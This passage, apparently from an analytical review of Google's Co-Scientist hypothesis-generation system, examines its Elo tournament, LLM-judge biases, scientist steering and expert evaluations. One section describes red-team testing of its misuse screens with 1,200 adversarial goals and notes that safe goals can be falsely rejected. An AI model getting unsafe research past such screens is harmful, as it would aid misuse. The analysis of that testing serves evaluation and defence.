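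| Matches | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 general matches, with answers at any rating | The prompts did about equally well | The debate prompt did better |
| 1,800 matches between highly rated answers | The debate prompt did better | The debate prompt did better |

The second row is the harder test because the judge has already picked a highly rated wrong answer as the winner of several matches. The developers call the debate prompt's advantage here significant, but they plot the AUCs without giving the values in the text, so its size is hard to state. The results support their decision to reserve debates for the top-ranked hypotheses, at least with the older model, for which debates brought no benefit in general matches.

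The tests do not isolate the effect of debating, because the debate prompt also lists correctness as a criterion and lets the model reason at greater length. A single-turn prompt with the same criteria, or a majority vote among several single-turn comparisons, might do as well with the same amount of computation.

The developers also examined how swapping the order of the answers affected 2,000 matches with each model. With the single-turn prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever answer came second. The debate prompt almost eliminated this tendency, perhaps because the panel has to summarise both answers before it judges either.

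The order of the options often affects the answer in tests of this kind. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering decisions, and reports that many models change their answers when the options are swapped. It counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25% on average, and always picking the second option would score zero.

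Co-Scientist could apply a similar rule by playing each match in both orders and recording a draw when the verdicts differ. This would double the requests, but it would help most in single-turn matches, which take little compute and are where the bias was strongest. Choosing the order at random would need no extra requests and would stop the bias from favouring any particular hypothesis, although the results would still be noisy. The published design does not specify how the Ranking agent orders a pair.

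### Whether higher-rated answers are right

The best evidence that higher-rated responses are more likely to be correct comes from a test on GPQA diamond questions. The tournament rated the system's responses without access to the answer key. The developers then grouped the responses into 50-point rating bands and calculated the percentage of correct responses in each.

A high band could have higher accuracy simply because it contained mostly easy questions. To check for this, the developers had Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times on its own. They used the share of correct answers as a measure of each question's difficulty and averaged these shares within each band. They also looked at how accuracy changed with a response's rank among answers to the same question, which is a cleaner comparison because the question stays the same.

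Higher-rated responses were correct more often on both measures. The top-rated response was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

That figure shows what the tournament achieved with Gemini 2.0, but GPQA has since become much easier for the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes it as "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models now answer so many questions correctly that their scores hardly differ. GPQA would also be a weak test of the ranking now, because when nearly every response is correct, even a poor ranking method will usually put a correct one first.

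The result may also not apply to open research questions, for a more basic reason. A judge comparing two answers to a GPQA question can solve the problem itself and choose the answer that matches, which may be why the tournament ranked the GPQA responses well. It can't do that with the ALS hypotheses, because nobody knows the answer yet and the evidence needed to work it out doesn't exist.

The right answer to a multiple-choice question is also likely to come up many times, so if 20 of 32 responses choose option C, that is some evidence that C is right. The developers used the 32 responses to gauge each question's difficulty, and did not compare the tournament's choice with a majority vote in this analysis. Open-ended hypotheses rarely match exactly, and when they do, the cause may be the model's tendency to repeat certain ideas.

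The system's correctness reviews were less accurate on the paper QA benchmark than on GPQA. The tournament judges read those reviews, so the judges' accuracy very likely dropped too.

### Preferences that run in circles

An Elo rating assumes that each hypothesis has a single level of strength. With several criteria, a perfectly consistent judge can break that assumption. Suppose three hypotheses have these scores, where 3 is best:

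| Hypothesis | Novelty | Plausibility | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the judge picks whichever hypothesis is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking can match all three results.

Elo handles a complete circle reasonably well. If the three start at 1200 and play those matches in that order with a K of 32, they finish at about 1198, 1201 and 1201, which correctly suggests that no hypothesis is best overall. The ratings can mislead when the tournament includes only some of the matches. If it stops before C meets A, the ratings are about 1216, 1201 and 1183, and A looks like a clear leader even though it would lose to C, which is in last place.

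Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations, citing work by Hamilton and colleagues on circular preferences (where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), but consider it a good proxy for relative rank. That is reasonable for Co-Scientist's purposes, because the scientist receives a list rather than a single winner, and A, B and C would probably all appear on it. Circular preferences matter more for the Evolution agent, which takes only the top five hypotheses in the pseudocode. Separate ratings for novelty, plausibility and testability would avoid the problem and let the scientist decide how much each one counts.

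### Persuasive arguments and shared preferences

A judge that compares two hypotheses by reading them can favor the one that is better argued. If the nuclear pore hypothesis is wrong but clearly explained, it may beat a correct hypothesis that is poorly explained. The Evolution agent could strengthen this bias over a long run, because it rewrites the winning hypotheses.

The developers defend the use of debates by citing an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. The reasoning is that a false claim gives an opponent something to attack. But the models in that experiment argued for opposing answers, whereas Co-Scientist's published prompt creates a panel with no sides. The reasoning also assumes that someone can expose the false claim. The reviews help when the literature contradicts a hypothesis, but they can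 do little when nobody has run the crucial experiment.

The judge also runs on the same base model as the agents that wrote the hypotheses, so it may miss the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues give the example of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated itself. They contrast this with systems such as FunSearch, which tests the programs a model proposes by running them. Co-Scientist's tournament ranks hypotheses without an outside check of this kind.

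Using a different model as the judge would probably help with some errors, but models also share preferences. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent machine-learning papers. They controlled for order and compared the models' choices with the directions the papers' authors proposed. Some of the models' disagreements with the authors were stable, and different models shared some of them. The models often favoured scaling up or generalising a result.

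Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choices as correct, so the models may sometimes have had the better idea. Even so, different judges in a tournament could share a bias, and their agreement would make the ranking look more certain than it is.

### How well models judge research proposals

The most direct evidence on how well models judge open-ended research comes from AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The task closely resembles a tournament match, partly because a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals.

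Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals. Four of them assessed each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs.

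The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. Chance could explain the results of all the other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are newer than the Gemini 2.0 models in Co-Scientist's main study.

Several of the details bear on Co-Scientist's design:

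- Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computation to reason. This fits the idea that debates help, but no other model improved in both of the formats that Baig and colleagues tried.
- When Fable 5 scored one proposal at a time, it still reached 58%. Direct comparison therefore gave it little or no advantage over separate scores.
- Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order did worse even after the researchers averaged both orders, so removing the order effect may not fix the weak judgement behind it.
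- Models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one.

The last result is a concern for Co-Scientist because every match in a run compares two answers to the same research goal, and both judging prompts include that goal. But scientists using Co-Scientist want hypotheses that fit their goal, while the researchers in the experiment were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. Some of what counted as a mistake in the experiment would therefore be correct in the tournament. A judge could still reward a hypothesis for repeating the goal's wording and overlook a better one that approaches the problem differently.

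The test is small, and Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty for each model at roughly 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is only narrowly better than guessing. The human figure is also an estimate, from comparing scores that different researchers gave the two proposals. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule gives this some support, since the researchers, working alone, had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. Co-Scientist's judges have the advantage of reading reviews based on a literature search.

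Researchers' preferences are also an imperfect measure of which hypothesis is better. Before discussion, and without any filter for confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because the difference seemed clear. Many of Co-Scientist's matches are between similar hypotheses, where experts might not agree on a winner either. Experts can also misjudge which proposals will fail and which will turn out to be important.

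Even a judge that is right 60% of the time can produce a useful ranking if its mistakes are random. With that judge, the better of two hypotheses would win most of 11 independent matches about 75% of the time, compared with 98% for a judge that is right 77% of the time. But if the judge makes the same mistake whenever it sees a certain kind of hypothesis, more matches will only make the wrong rating more stable. The shared preferences that Trehan and Chopra found suggest that some mistakes are of this kind, so extra matches will probably help less than they would if all mistakes were random.

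*TastyBench* had models compare summaries of published papers in pairs and found that their rankings were bad at predicting how quickly the papers gained citations, although its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality.

A stronger test of the tournament would use open-ended proposals that people had already assessed carefully. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one possible source, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Running the Ranking agent on a set like this would show whether its ratings agree with expert judgement when there is no multiple-choice answer. For biology, the developers could have the agent rank hypotheses whose experiments had finished but were not yet public, then check whether those that held up had higher ratings.

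## How scientists direct the system and what safety checks apply

A scientist can intervene at five points in a run, to make up for some of the tournament's weaknesses or to influence what the agents write. The first example in the table comes from the published ALS goal, and the others are invented.

| What the scientist does | What changes inside the system | Example with the ALS goal |
|---|---|---|
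| Defines the goal | The research plan configuration, which feeds the prompts for writing and judging | Asks for a mechanism involving phosphorylation of a nuclear pore protein |
| Refines the goal | The configuration for later work | Limits experiments to motor neurons grown from patients' cells |
| Reviews a hypothesis | The pool of reviews, and possibly the critique that the other agents read | Points out that an unpublished experiment on Nup62 failed |
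| Contributes a hypothesis | The list of tournament entries | Proposes that one overactive enzyme attaches the phosphate groups |
| Makes the final selection | Nothing, because the run is over | Chooses to test Nup62 and ignores Nup98 |

According to Nature Asia, the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both say a scientist would always be "in the loop". Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) takes this to mean that researchers regularly use their judgement to direct the system. The phrase covers very different amounts of involvement, since it applies both to someone who types three sentences and comes back the next day to pick a hypothesis and to someone who spends a week adding reviews.

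### Defining and refining the goal

Of the ways scientists can steer the system, defining the goal has the widest effect. Suppose the ALS scientist had added that the laboratory has no animals and needs a result within six months. If the system recorded this as a preference, the Generation agent would receive it when proposing experiments, and the tournament judges would receive it in every match. The actual goal called only for a "feasible" experiment, so the agents had to infer what this laboratory could do.

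A mistaken goal has an equally wide effect. The ALS goal assumes that phosphorylation of a nuclear pore protein is involved in the disease. If that is wrong, the system could still produce a hundred well-argued hypotheses based on it, because fitting the goal is one of the criteria for judging them. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on generative AI and the genomics literature, notes that AI co-scientists still depend on people to frame the problem.

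One way around this is to ask the opposite question. Google suggests several ways to frame a research challenge in Hypothesis Generation, its tool for individual researchers, including evaluating a rationale and looking for reasons why something would fail. The ALS scientist could therefore run a second goal asking why blocking the phosphorylation of Nup62 might not protect motor neurons. If the answers were convincing, the scientist would need to rethink the first goal before anyone spent money on it.

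Gottweis and colleagues also let scientists refine the goal after seeing some results. They do not explain what happens to hypotheses' existing ratings, which the judges awarded under the old goal. For example, a hypothesis might have reached 1400 because it was original, but the scientist now cares mainly about cost. If the hypothesis is only average under the new criteria and wins half its matches against opponents rated 1200, it would still be at about 1330 after ten more matches, using the chess constants given earlier. It could stay near the top of the list for a long time because of a preference the scientist has dropped.

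Starting a new run avoids the problem, and Google recommends roughly this for the released tool. According to its help page, the shorter standard run is for getting quick results while testing and refining a goal, and the advanced run is for deeper analysis.

### Adding reviews and hypotheses

A scientist's review joins those written by the Reflection agent, so it can affect both the tournament matches and the meta-review critique.

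Writing a review is probably the best way for a scientist to supply knowledge that isn't in the literature. If the ALS scientist's laboratory once removed the phosphate groups from Nup62, saw no change in TDP-43 and never published the result, a search wouldn't find it, but the scientist could report it in a two-line review.

But a scientist's comment might have little effect beyond the hypothesis it addresses, because the Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and the scientist may make a point only once. Gottweis and colleagues publish no rule that gives human reviews more weight than automated ones, so a single expert comment could be overlooked among dozens of reviews by the model. An objection that applies to many hypotheses would be safer in the research goal, where every agent will see it.

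Scientists can steer the system more directly by contributing a hypothesis, which the system ranks alongside its own and can combine with them. Every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200, so one that joined late and met only opponents rated 1400 would need ten wins in a row to overtake them. It might never reach the top five that the Evolution agent reworks. Scientists who already have a favourite explanation give it a better chance by entering it at the start.

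The published design lets scientists add a review or a tournament entry during a run, but Google's help page for the released tool gives no steps for doing either. Users of the tool can put a hypothesis into the opening prompt and question an agent about the ideas in the finished report.

### Private papers and specialised tools

Scientists can also change what the agents read by supplying a private collection of papers. Google Cloud's *Accelerate scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a slide deck for business customers, lists a customer's internal data among the system's inputs. A drug company's data could include years of failed experiments that were never available to outside models.

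A laboratory's private collection of papers can enrich the agents' search but also narrow it. A laboratory that has studied the nuclear pore for a decade will mostly have papers on that subject. If the agents relied on those alone, they might overstate how well the literature supports a hypothesis, or call it new because the laboratory never collected the paper that first proposed it. Searching the web as well should reduce both problems.

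Databases are useful when the possible answers form a list. For example, a search for an existing drug can start from a database of approved drugs, which keeps the agents from making one up. Google DeepMind is also testing AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, as a tool for Co-Scientist in selected collaborations. AlphaFold would be of limited use for the ALS hypothesis because Nup98 and Nup62 both contain long, flexible stretches with no fixed shape.

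*Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents in science, observes that models know much of what scientists have written down but lack tacit knowledge, such as how to coax a cell line into growing. The essay describes agent "skills" as a partial remedy. These are detailed instructions that users write for their own discipline or laboratory. A skill for the ALS project might explain how long the motor neurons survive and how much stress they can take. But tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, so a written skill will capture only some of it.

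In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Schmidgall and colleagues at Google extended Co-Scientist to materials science and connected it to a partly automated reactor that grows thin layers of material from gases. Co-Scientist used the Gemini 3 Deep Think model to adapt growth recipes to the laboratory's constraints in minutes. The team also had it design a safer chemical route to MXenes, a family of very thin materials. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled the intended one in key respects, but the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

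### How much of a scientist's time it takes

In the leukaemia study, which ended in laboratory tests, experts needed less than an hour to set the goal and only about three hours to review the results, according to Gottweis and colleagues.

However, the figures cover only the start and end of a run. They leave out the hours of computation in between, and the time people spend learning to write a good goal and discarding runs that produced nothing useful. The largest omission is the laboratory work, which can take months and can be entirely wasted on a plausible but wrong hypothesis.

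The three hours also limit how much a person can check. At the *TASTE* researchers' pace of six minutes per proposal, an expert can review 30 hypotheses in that time. At 20 minutes each, which is still quick for an argument like the ALS one with at least nine assumptions, the expert can review nine. If a run produces 100 hypotheses, the expert will not read most of them, and the tournament determines which ones go unread.

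Reviewing hypotheses may also take longer in other fields. Ars Technica describes those in both the Co-Scientist and Robin papers as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". An oncologist reviewing one will often know the drug, its side effects and the usual tests. Checking a proposed new mechanism for ALS could easily take an afternoon, because the reviewer can't rely on the same kind of existing knowledge.

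Saving time on hypotheses can also lengthen the queue for testing them. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers *AI in Science*, a September 2026 report by Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The report found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The 637 US and UK scientists in the report estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. For scientists whose backlog has grown, a tool that supplies more hypotheses is useful only if it also helps them drop some.

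### When experts supply the first idea

Scientists can get higher-rated hypotheses from Co-Scientist by giving it their own to refine. Gottweis and colleagues examined this with 15 research goals for which experts had written their "best guess" at a solution. Co-Scientist refined these guesses, and the refined versions eventually earned higher Elo ratings than the hypotheses the system had generated by itself.

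This result is encouraging for scientists who want to develop their own ideas with the system. An expert's guess draws on experience that a model may lack, and the system can then spend hours adding evidence and fixing weak steps. The result is also consistent with the concern that the system's own ideas resemble one another, since an outside hypothesis gives the Evolution agent something different to work with.

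The developers call the finding preliminary, and 15 goals is a small sample. If the two kinds of hypothesis were equally good, each would have an even chance of coming out ahead on any goal. The refined expert versions would therefore have to come out ahead on at least 12 of the 15 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

The ratings also come from Co-Scientist's own tournament, so they reflect which hypotheses the judging model ranks higher. No laboratory has tested whether the refined hypotheses are more often true. If the experts' hypotheses went through more rounds of rewriting than the others, the extra computation could explain some of their lead.

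It would also help to know how much of the expert's idea remains after several rounds. The refined hypothesis might keep the expert's central claim and add a better experiment, or it might share only the topic. A more informative study would have other experts compare the original guess, the refined guess and the system's own best idea without knowing which was which. It could also include a version that the original expert had spent a few hours revising without the system, to show whether Co-Scientist improves the idea more than the expert's own revision does.

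### What users have reported

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the system a question about bacteria that his team had already answered but not published. He told the BBC in February 2025 that the system's top hypothesis was correct. He said the other four also made sense, and that the team had started working on one it had never considered before. His account covers the opening question and the finished list, so it doesn't show how well the system responds to corrections during a run.

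Penadés has a stake in the project. Google DeepMind's launch post names Penadés among its key contributors, along with Tiago Costa, who also worked on the bacteria study, and Gary Peltz, who led the liver study at Stanford. Schmidgall's team works at Google. Their reports are still informative because they have used the system more than almost anyone else, but the reports may lean positive, since people who found the system useless had less reason to become co-authors.

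The launch post also mentions collaborators from over 100 institutions who helped test the system, but it does not report how many of them found a hypothesis worth testing or how many stopped after one try. *Scientific slop* describes the Stanford and Imperial examples as preliminary. Now that Google has begun to give individual researchers access, a simple survey of everyone who completed a run would be more useful than more success stories.

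### Steering, supervision and selection

The five interactions let a scientist influence the system in three ways. The scientist can steer what the system explores, as when the ALS scientist asks for hypotheses about nuclear pore proteins. The scientist can also supervise the work and catch errors, such as a review that misreads an article on TDP-43, and can choose from the final list.

Co-Scientist supports selection best, because the scientist gets a ranked list and an overview to choose from. It makes sense to leave the final choice to a person. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One* (2026) treats writing plausible hypotheses as a largely solved problem and identifying the correct or promising ones as harder. However, the ranking limits the scientist's choice, because few people will read past the first 20 or so entries. If the tournament ranks the best idea 60th, the scientist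 is unlikely to see it.

Scientists have more influence at the start of a run, when their goal and preferences reach almost every agent. Their influence is weaker once the run is under way, because a hypothesis they add late has to climb from the starting Elo rating of 1200, and a review they write might not be reflected in the system's critique.

The design supports supervision least. Scientists can check the reviews and the list of assumptions behind a hypothesis, but they have to find the errors in long, fluent documents, and the system's own assessments don't reliably indicate where to look. A reader would have to repeat the search to check a verdict that cites no articles, like the one in the ALS sample. Three hours is not enough to do that for many hypotheses.

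*Scientific slop* suggests that as such systems become more automated, scientists may shift from investigating directly to supervising, auditing or approving what machines produce. These three roles are quite different. For example, a scientist who reads ten summaries and approves the highest-rated one has made a selection but has not supervised the work.

Laboratories could improve supervision without changing the software. One scientist could score a sample of hypotheses before seeing their ratings, so the ratings could not influence the scores. Another could focus solely on refuting the top hypothesis. Large disagreements between the scientists and the tournament would show where the tournament ranked hypotheses poorly for that goal.

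Good records would help other people see what the scientists and the system each contributed. Google suggests a sentence for a paper's methods section, stating that the authors used Hypothesis Generation to generate and prioritise hypotheses and experimental designs, and giving the date. The sentence doesn't include how highly the tool ranked the hypothesis the scientists chose, or how much they changed it. The released tool saves the specifications of each run with its report, so authors could publish those along with the full ranked list.

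These details affect what a successful experiment proves. Li argues that when selected candidates work under particular laboratory conditions, the result is evidence of what the system produced "in expert-guided settings". It might do much worse with a vague goal and no expert to choose among its proposals.

### Screening for dangerous research

Someone could misuse a biology research tool to cause disease. Gottweis and colleagues describe safeguards that apply at different stages of a run. The system first screens the research goal and rejects it if it appears unsafe. It then screens each hypothesis, because an acceptable goal can still lead to a dangerous idea. It keeps any hypothesis that fails out of the tournament and does not show it to the user. During the run, the Meta-review agent's summaries help monitor the general direction of the research. The system also logs its activity so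 that people can examine it later.

Screening requires some understanding of context. One version of the ALS experiment uses arsenite, a poisonous arsenic compound, to stress cells. A filter based only on the names of poisons would reject this routine laboratory method. Because the system hides rejected hypotheses, the scientist might never know that it had discarded a good one.

The developers tested the screening with 1,200 adversarial goals, which were designed to get unsafe research past the system, and about 2,000 safe ones. They report that the system passed. The safe goals were necessary because a system that refused every request would block all the adversarial goals but be useless.

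If passing means that the system made no mistakes on the adversarial goals, a standard calculation puts an upper limit on its failure rate, p. The limit is the rate at which 1,200 correct refusals in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)¹²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0025

The true rate would then probably be below 0.25%, or one in 400. This estimate applies only to goals like those in the test. Real attackers can reword a request after each refusal, and they need to succeed only once. The test cases were also research goals, so the result is weaker evidence about how well the system screens hypotheses that come up later in a run.

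The developers have not published the dataset, which is defensible because a collection of dangerous requests could help people with harmful aims. But without it, outsiders can't tell whether the adversarial goals were subtle or obvious, or whether the safe ones included difficult cases such as legitimate research on dangerous bacteria. Independent specialists could examine the dataset under a confidentiality agreement and publish an assessment of its difficulty.

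Even a very accurate screen will stop some honest researchers. Suppose users enter 100,000 goals, ten of them malicious, and the system wrongly rejects one safe goal in every 1,000. It would reject about 100 safe goals along with the ten malicious ones. A rejection would be weak evidence of bad intent, so someone would need to read the logs before acting on it. Gottweis and colleagues do not say who reads the logs or how often.

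Google DeepMind said in its May 2026 launch post that Co-Scientist had gone through extensive internal and external safety evaluations. Because the system is proficient in the life and physical sciences, the company also ran independent evaluations of whether people could misuse it in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. It used the findings to develop custom safety classifiers, models that sort text into categories. These flag unethical research goals and reduce the chance that unsafe information reaches the user.

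The evaluations led to changes, which is a good sign, but the post doesn't name the evaluators or give any scores. It also doesn't explain how the new classifiers relate to the screening in the *Nature* paper, so the result on 1,200 goals may apply to an older set of checks.

None of this screening tests whether a proposed treatment would be safe for patients. Google DeepMind says that Co-Scientist does not replace scientific or clinical expertise and that users are responsible for the decisions they make with it. A laboratory would usually need an ethics committee's approval to test the ALS hypothesis on cells from new patients, even if the goal and the hypothesis had passed every automated check.

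## Whether the whole system produces better hypotheses

Tests of single agents do not show whether Co-Scientist as a whole gives a scientist better ideas than an ordinary language model would. The developers tried to find out using the system's own ratings, comparisons with other models and expert reviews.

### Ratings over the course of a run

To see whether more computation helps, Gottweis and colleagues tracked the Elo ratings of hypotheses for 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, with some in mathematics and physics. They divided each run into ten equal periods and grouped the hypotheses by when they were written. For each period, they took the highest rating and the average of the ten highest, then averaged each measure across all the goals. Both measures rose throughout the run, and neither had levelled off by the end.

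The system's judge tends to rate later hypotheses above earlier ones, even though every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200 and later ones have less time to raise it. Feedback between the agents evidently changes what they write in ways that the judge rates higher.

It is harder to tell whether the hypotheses also become more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not directly optimise the rating. But it keeps reworking the hypotheses that win matches, so a bias in the judging could also raise the ratings.

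An Elo rating also has no ceiling, unlike accuracy on a test with an answer key, which can't exceed 100% and stops rising when a system runs out of questions it can solve. Elo depends only on wins against other hypotheses in the same pool. If each new version of an idea beat the previous one 64% of the time, its rating would settle about 100 points higher, however trivial the changes were. Ratings of this kind could therefore keep rising after the hypotheses had stopped improving, so the lack of levelling off is weak evidence for the developers' view that still longer runs could bring further gains.

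Each slice covers a share of a run's time, not a set amount of computation. A two-hour run and a two-day run both end at 100%, so a scientist can't use the curve to estimate what another day would add. The best rating in a slice could also rise just because the agents wrote more hypotheses later in the run.

Higher-rated answers were more often right on GPQA, which gives some reason to trust the ratings. A more direct check would be to show experts the top hypothesis from the first slice of a run and the top one from the last, in random order and without their ratings. Gottweis and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't report how often the system had rediscovered the published idea after each hour, which the paper QA benchmark could be used to measure.

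### Fifteen goals and five rival models

Ratings within one system can't show how it compares with others, so the developers also set up a direct comparison. Seven biomedical researchers, all postdoctoral researchers or faculty members with doctorates, wrote 15 difficult research goals in a common format, with a title, aims, preferences, desired attributes and limits on experimental techniques. They also supplied the "best guess" solutions that Co-Scientist refined in the test of expert-written ideas.

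For each goal, a tournament compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with the expert's guess and with the output of five models: Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist eventually overtook them all, but o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using much less computation and time. The developers plot the Elo ratings but don't state in the text how large the gap was or how much computation and time each system used, so readers can't work out how much more of either each extra Elo point took.

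The contest gave Co-Scientist an advantage because it used Co-Scientist's own rating method, and similar judgments had already shaped its hypotheses during the run. The other models had no such feedback. An expert's guess may also have been much shorter than a proposal rewritten several times, and a judge that reads text could rate the guess lower for being short.

Selection probably helped as well. A run produces many hypotheses and ranks them, whereas a user normally gets one answer from a model such as o1. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A program that asked Gemini the same question 100 times and chose well would therefore easily beat a single answer from Gemini. The scientist would benefit just as much, without specialised agents.

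The results also come from models of late 2024 and early 2025. In the *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues name Gemini 3, GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 as newer models that the design could use. By November 2026, *InsightPro* (2026) was testing idea generation on GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The developers expect Co-Scientist to improve with its base model, which seems likely. But rival models have also improved, and the *Nature* paper does not repeat the comparison with current models on both sides. Two cheap reasoning models were already competitive in early 2025, so the earlier gap may no longer hold.

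### What experts and model judges preferred

For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had written them compared answers from Co-Scientist, the two Gemini 2.0 models and o1 without knowing which system had produced which. They ranked the four sets of answers from 1 (most preferred) to 4, and rated their novelty and impact from 1 to 5.

Co-Scientist came first on all three measures, with 3.64 for novelty, 3.09 for impact and an average rank of 2.36. The rank needs a reference point. If an expert ranks four systems without ties, their average rank is always the same:

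(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5

Co-Scientist's ranks over the 11 goals add up to 26, where random placing would give 27.5 on average, so its average rank was only 0.14 of a place better than the middle. If it had finished two places lower on one goal, it would have been below average. A system placed at random would do at least as well about 39% of the time.

The comparison looks weaker still because one system would probably come first even by chance. If the experts had ranked the four answers at random every time, the system with the best average would typically have scored about 2.1. The winning score of 2.36 is closer to the midpoint of 2.5, which suggests that the experts had no consistent favourite.

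The novelty and impact ratings are a little more encouraging because they point the same way, although 3.09 is close to the midpoint of the scale. The error bars in the chart of these results show "probable errors", a range that should contain the true value only about half the time. Bars for the more familiar 95% interval would be almost three times as long.

The developers also had four language models, two from OpenAI (o3-mini and o1-preview) and two Gemini 2.0 models, rank the same four systems on all 15 goals. All four judges ranked Co-Scientist highest on average. Bias toward a judge's own model family can't explain this by itself, since the OpenAI judges ranked Co-Scientist above o1 and the Gemini judges ranked it above plain Gemini.

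However, the four model judges' rankings are not four independent results, because the judges read the same 15 sets of answers and models share some preferences about research. Gottweis and colleagues call these rankings highly concordant with the experts' assessments. Both groups put Co-Scientist first, but the experts put it only slightly ahead of the rest. A model might rate a thorough, well-organised proposal more highly than someone who has spent years on the problem would.

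Ding and colleagues rank human judgement and model opinion lowest on their scale of verification signals, below formal proofs, tests that a computer can run, and physical experiments. Gottweis and colleagues describe the expert ratings as subjective and say that the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

### Seventy-eight drug proposals

In a larger review, experts assessed 78 proposals to use existing drugs against cancers for which they were not approved. Co-Scientist wrote each proposal as a Specific Aims page for a grant application, with a disease description, an unmet need, a proposed solution and three aims. The proposals covered 16 types of cancer. Acute myeloid leukaemia was the most common, with 13 proposals.

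Nine haematologists and oncologists from one institution, with an average of 6.7 years of clinical experience, reviewed the proposals in two groups, each of which assessed all 78. They marked their agreement with 15 statements, five about clinical significance and ten about rigour and feasibility. Both groups mostly chose "Agree" or "Strongly Agree". The correlation between the groups' ratings was 0.745, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means unrelated ordering.

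Before the review, an oncologist removed proposals that were clinically implausible, unlikely to succeed in patients or outside the reviewers' specialities, so the reviewers never saw the weakest ones. Some of the drugs removed, for example, were too toxic or worked in a way that did not fit the tumour's biology.

Pamidronate, a drug that protects bone, shows why this screening was needed. Cancer patients who took it did better in some studies, but mainly because they had fewer fractures and other bone problems. A system that relies on published associations could mistake this benefit for an effect on the tumour.

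Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may partly explain the high ratings, but they do not report how many proposals it removed. The 78 proposals that the oncologist kept could have been 78% of an initial 100 or 10% of an initial 780. A scientist using the system would have to reject far more proposals in the second case, yet the reviewers could have given the same ratings in both.

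The agreement between the groups shows that the ratings were not arbitrary. But as the developers note, colleagues at one hospital may share habits and blind spots, so the ratings could still be wrong. The reviewers saw no proposals from human researchers or from Gemini alone, so the study can't show that Co-Scientist's proposals were better than theirs or Gemini's.

One published example proposes lapatinib, a breast cancer drug, for colon cancer. The proposal includes the caveat that the drug alone has had limited effect in unselected patients with colorectal cancer, and suggests choosing patients by the molecular features of their tumours. The reviewers strongly agreed with 11 of the 15 statements about it. They were judging the case for a study, which can be strong even if the drug has already had disappointing results.

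### Separating the agents from the computation

Even a clear win over Gemini 2.0 would not have shown that dividing the work among agents matters, because Co-Scientist also had more computation, more candidates to choose from and repeated searches of the literature. A fair test would compare Co-Scientist with the same base model, given the same tools and amount of computation but no specialised agents.

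The closest the *Nature* paper comes to the missing test is when the developers used 32 answers from Gemini 2.0 to gauge the difficulty of each GPQA question. They didn't give Gemini the same amount of computation as Co-Scientist or select its best answer, so the results can't substitute for that test.

Researchers have run such tests on other multi-agent systems. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies, using an accounting rule that comes down to this:

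gain over one answer = gain from more computation + gain from coordination

An experiment by Choi and colleagues, one of the nine, shows how the two parts can have opposite signs. It covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer from one model | 67.0% |
| Five agents that answer and then debate | 71.5% |
| Majority vote among the five answers, before any debate | 74.7% |

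The agents would have done better to vote on their first answers than to debate, and voting would have taken less computation. The debate still did 4.5 percentage points better than a single answer, but that gain came from the extra answers, and the discussion reduced it.

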